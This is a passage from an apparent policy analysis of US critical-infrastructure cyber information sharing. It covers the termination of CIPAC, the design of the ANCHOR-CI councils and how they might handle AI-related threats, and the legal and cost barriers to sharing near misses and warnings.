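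CIPAC was the most durable of these efforts, but it depended on the Homeland Security Secretary because Congress had never written it into law. DHS announced on 22 November 2024 that it was renewing the council's charter, then terminated the council in a notice dated 12 March 2025. According to Smart Cities Dive, the administration gave little explanation beyond saying that the council was not flexible enough for modern threats.

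The end of CIPAC seems to have reduced sharing more clearly than the lapses of the 2015 Act did. *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, reports that the oil and natural gas sector stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until DHS restored legal protections. Industry representatives also told Cybersecurity Dive that their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with officials.

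The 2015 Act was in force for most of this time, so companies could still have sent the government the address of an attacker's server. The oil and gas companies withheld a group's conclusions, which are much harder to fit into the Act's definition of an indicator. For AI, losing such conclusions may be worse than losing indicators, because an explanation of why an agent misbehaved is more like a conclusion than an address.

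The government kept other forums during the gap, including the JCDC, the Energy Department's Energy Threat Analysis Center and the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The former CISA employee argues that none of them replaced the councils as a regular place to work out what operators needed.

Companies also tried to fill the gap themselves through a private cross-sector alliance called ACI. Its leaders said it would complement the ISACs and sector councils. CyberMaterial reports that Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, warned that industry groups acting without federal oversight lack government intelligence and CIPAC's antitrust immunity. The 2015 Act covers part of the antitrust problem, since it lets competitors exchange indicators and help one another deal with an attack. It gives less protection to competitors who want to plan together how to ration a service in an emergency.

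### ANCHOR-CI

DHS announced a replacement on 1 July 2026, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It allows four types of council. The last column of the table below lists ways each could handle AI threats. The idea of a cross-sector council on AI comes from the former CISA employee's article.

| Type of council | Whom it brings together | A possible use for AI threats |
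| --- | --- | --- |
| Sector | Operators in one sector and the agencies that work with them | Hospitals compare problems with AI note-takers |
| Cross-sector | Sectors that face the same threat or depend on one another | A council on AI threats |
| Industry | An industry that serves several sectors | AI developers and their cloud suppliers |
| Regional | Operators and governments in one area | Small utilities and town governments that use the same AI product |

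The industry council could matter most for AI. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official, points out in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that cloud providers, data centres and advanced technology firms serve many sectors but don't fit neatly into any one of them. The same is true of AI developers. CISA could set up a council for them without waiting for the AI-ISAC, though the council would advise the government rather than send out daily warnings.

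ANCHOR-CI differs less from CIPAC than some of its supporters suggest. CIPAC also had a cross-sector council, and starting in 2006 it had the same exemption from transparency rules, although CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* calls that exemption a key difference.

#### Who chooses the members

The main change from CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI is who chooses the members. Companies ran their own sector councils under CIPAC, whereas ANCHOR-CI lets a sector's lead agency recommend members and CISA's director approve or remove them and appoint others. Each council must represent its community, with members that vary in size and location, and regional councils must give rural operators access.

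FDD thinks this could help CISA convene people quickly when a threat emerges, without waiting for an industry to reach consensus. It also notes that CISA's advisers found in 2022 that sectors varied in their ability to support national work on risk. The former CISA employee agrees that membership of the old councils could stagnate and the quality of their advice varied.

Murray worries that federal approval will add bureaucracy and weaken the independence that made the discussions candid. She argues that self-government helped the councils respond quickly, so she and FDD disagree about whether federal approval will speed up or slow down responses. FDD is probably right about a new threat that has no council yet, because CISA can choose people to deal with it. Murray's concern applies better to an established group whose members already know one another.

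The director's power could also make AI developers less candid. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, so developers might hesitate to criticise an agency that decides whether they keep their seats. CISA could reduce this worry by publishing its reasons for admitting and removing members, as FDD recommends.

#### What the public can see

ANCHOR-CI's councils can meet in private, as CIPAC's could. CISA hopes that private discussions will produce useful recommendations quickly, according to *CISA Establishes New Advisory Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure*, an article from AFCEA, a professional association for people in defence and security technology. CISA posted agendas for CIPAC's meetings from 2022 onwards, and it could do the same for ANCHOR-CI.

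An agenda that lists "AI agents in hospital billing" would show the public what the council is worried about without revealing which hospital had a problem. It could also prompt a hospital outside the council to ask Health-ISAC what members had heard.

Murray notes that the notice creating ANCHOR-CI leaves out many rules that CIPAC's charter included, such as those on ethics, records, membership lists and how meetings work. She expects CISA to put them in later bylaws. Until it does, a company can't easily tell who would hear what it shares.

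#### Legal protection

Observers disagree about whether ANCHOR-CI protects companies as well as CIPAC did. FDD says it keeps CIPAC's legal protections, but Smart Cities Dive says it lacks CIPAC's liability protection. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) calls liability protection one of CIPAC's most important features.

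The official documents support FDD on the exemption from open meetings. DHS used the same section of the Homeland Security Act to exempt both bodies from the advisory committee law. But that exemption doesn't protect against lawsuits. Smart Cities Dive doesn't identify the provision that DHS dropped, and DHS's 2023 notice about CIPAC mentions only the exemption. The critics may be describing a broader sense of security that companies had under CIPAC.

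Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, told Smart Cities Dive that industry leaders "counted on the legal protections" in CIPAC when they discussed vulnerabilities. If a hospital's lawyers think those protections are gone, they will advise caution whether or not they are right. DHS could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing a short explanation of what the 2015 Act, the meeting exemption and public records law each cover when a company speaks at a council.

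#### How long it will last

DHS chartered ANCHOR-CI in June 2026 for two years, according to a blog post by Paubox, a company that sells secure email to health organisations. The charter will expire in mid-2028 unless the Secretary extends it. Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC called the limited terms concerning, but CIPAC's charter also ran for two years at a time. A longer charter would probably offer little protection, since a Secretary ended CIPAC soon after a renewal. A law establishing the councils would be harder to undo.

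ANCHOR-CI has restored the legal basis for private meetings, but CISA doesn't seem to have announced the membership of any council since July, so it isn't yet clear whether companies will speak freely in those meetings.

### Do meetings replace warnings?

Critics of convening say it gives officials something to announce while the slower work of sending useful warnings goes undone. CIPAC's record partly supports them. After 17 years of its meetings, federal agencies still hadn't solved the long-standing problems that GAO described in 2023.

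The oil and gas companies' reaction suggests that the meetings were still worth having. A council can explain to officials why operators ignored an alert, or agree what a good one should contain. The official summary of ANCHOR-CI in Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026) describes a body that gives group advice and recommendations to the Secretary. Alerts themselves shouldn't go through a council, because an urgent warning would arrive too late if it waited for the next meeting.

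Meetings also take up a larger share of staff time at small organisations. Suppose a water utility joins a sector council, a regional council and a cross-sector council, and each meets for half a day every month. Attending them all takes 18 working days a year. If the utility has one IT person who works 230 days a year, that is about 8% of their time. For a bank with 300 security staff, it is less than 0.03% of the team's time.

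The bank's representative will therefore attend more often, know more people and have more influence on what the council recommends. FDD warns about duplicate meetings for companies with few staff, and Murray says even national companies probably can't join every regional council. Rules that require councils to include companies of different sizes help only if the small ones have the resources to attend.

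It would be cheaper for an ISAC to attend on behalf of its small members. In March 2026 Denise Anderson suggested a working group open to all sectors, an idea the National Council of ISACs was considering. The group would suit this approach because it would need one person from each interested centre instead of one from each utility. Its proposed subject was the responsible use of AI, so it would start with questions such as whether an ISAC should let a model write alerts.

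The group could also agree on a standard sentence that lets an ISAC pass an AI warning to other centres without asking the sender again. In the document assistant example, this would have saved the hospital several days. The centres wouldn't need a new law or much money, but each would have to persuade its own members to accept the wording.

### What would close each gap

Convening can help with each of the gaps between sectors, but none of them would close through meetings alone.

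| Gap | What a convener could do | What needs law or money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sectors with weak centres | Pair the sector with a stronger ISAC and give it a seat on a cross-sector council | Money for analysts |
| Small operators | Let an ISAC speak for them and agree on short, plain warnings | Money for fees and for staff to act on warnings |
| AI developers outside the sector system | Set up an industry council and exchange emergency contacts | Clearer definitions in the 2015 Act |
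| Near misses | Agree on a short report without names and discuss cases in private | Legal protection for candid accounts, and perhaps a duty to report the worst cases |
| Classified material | Have operators tell agencies which details they need in a tear-line version | Money for clearances, and changes to the rules on declassifying |
| Foreign partners | Invite foreign agencies to exercises and exchange contacts | A clear duty for an agency to warn abroad, with staff to do it |

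A convener could make the quickest progress with AI developers, because there are few large ones, they have enough staff to attend, and the Frontier Model Forum already brings six of them together. The missing participants are operators, who know what an AI failure does to patients or water supplies. CISA brought both groups into one exercise in 2024 and could do so again. An industry council could make the contact permanent.

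Small operators are at the other extreme. A council can tell a town what to do, but it can't install a fix for a town that has nobody to do it. Paying the fees of the organisations that left MS-ISAC would probably do more good than funding another council, since they didn't leave for lack of meetings.

Companies need both trust and legal protection to share near misses. An engineer is more likely to describe an embarrassing failure to people she has met, and a private session gives her somewhere to do it. But her company's lawyers will still ask what happens if a plaintiff demands the notes. The exemption from open-meeting rules doesn't settle that, and the 2015 Act may not protect the explanation of why an AI agent went wrong.

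Whether classified warnings are shared depends mostly on the agencies that hold them. In a private meeting, operators could tell those agencies which details they need, such as the name of an AI product and the setting to change, and that they don't need to know the source. This would help analysts write better tear-line versions. Operators still can't overrule an agency that decides even the product's name is too sensitive to share.

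Foreign partners took part in CISA's exercises, which are a good way to learn whom to call. A convener can do much more when it has authority over the participants. After its bank hacks, South Korea held an emergency meeting, and within days its regulators had ordered financial firms to check their systems and report back. An ANCHOR-CI council could recommend the same checks but couldn't order companies to make them.
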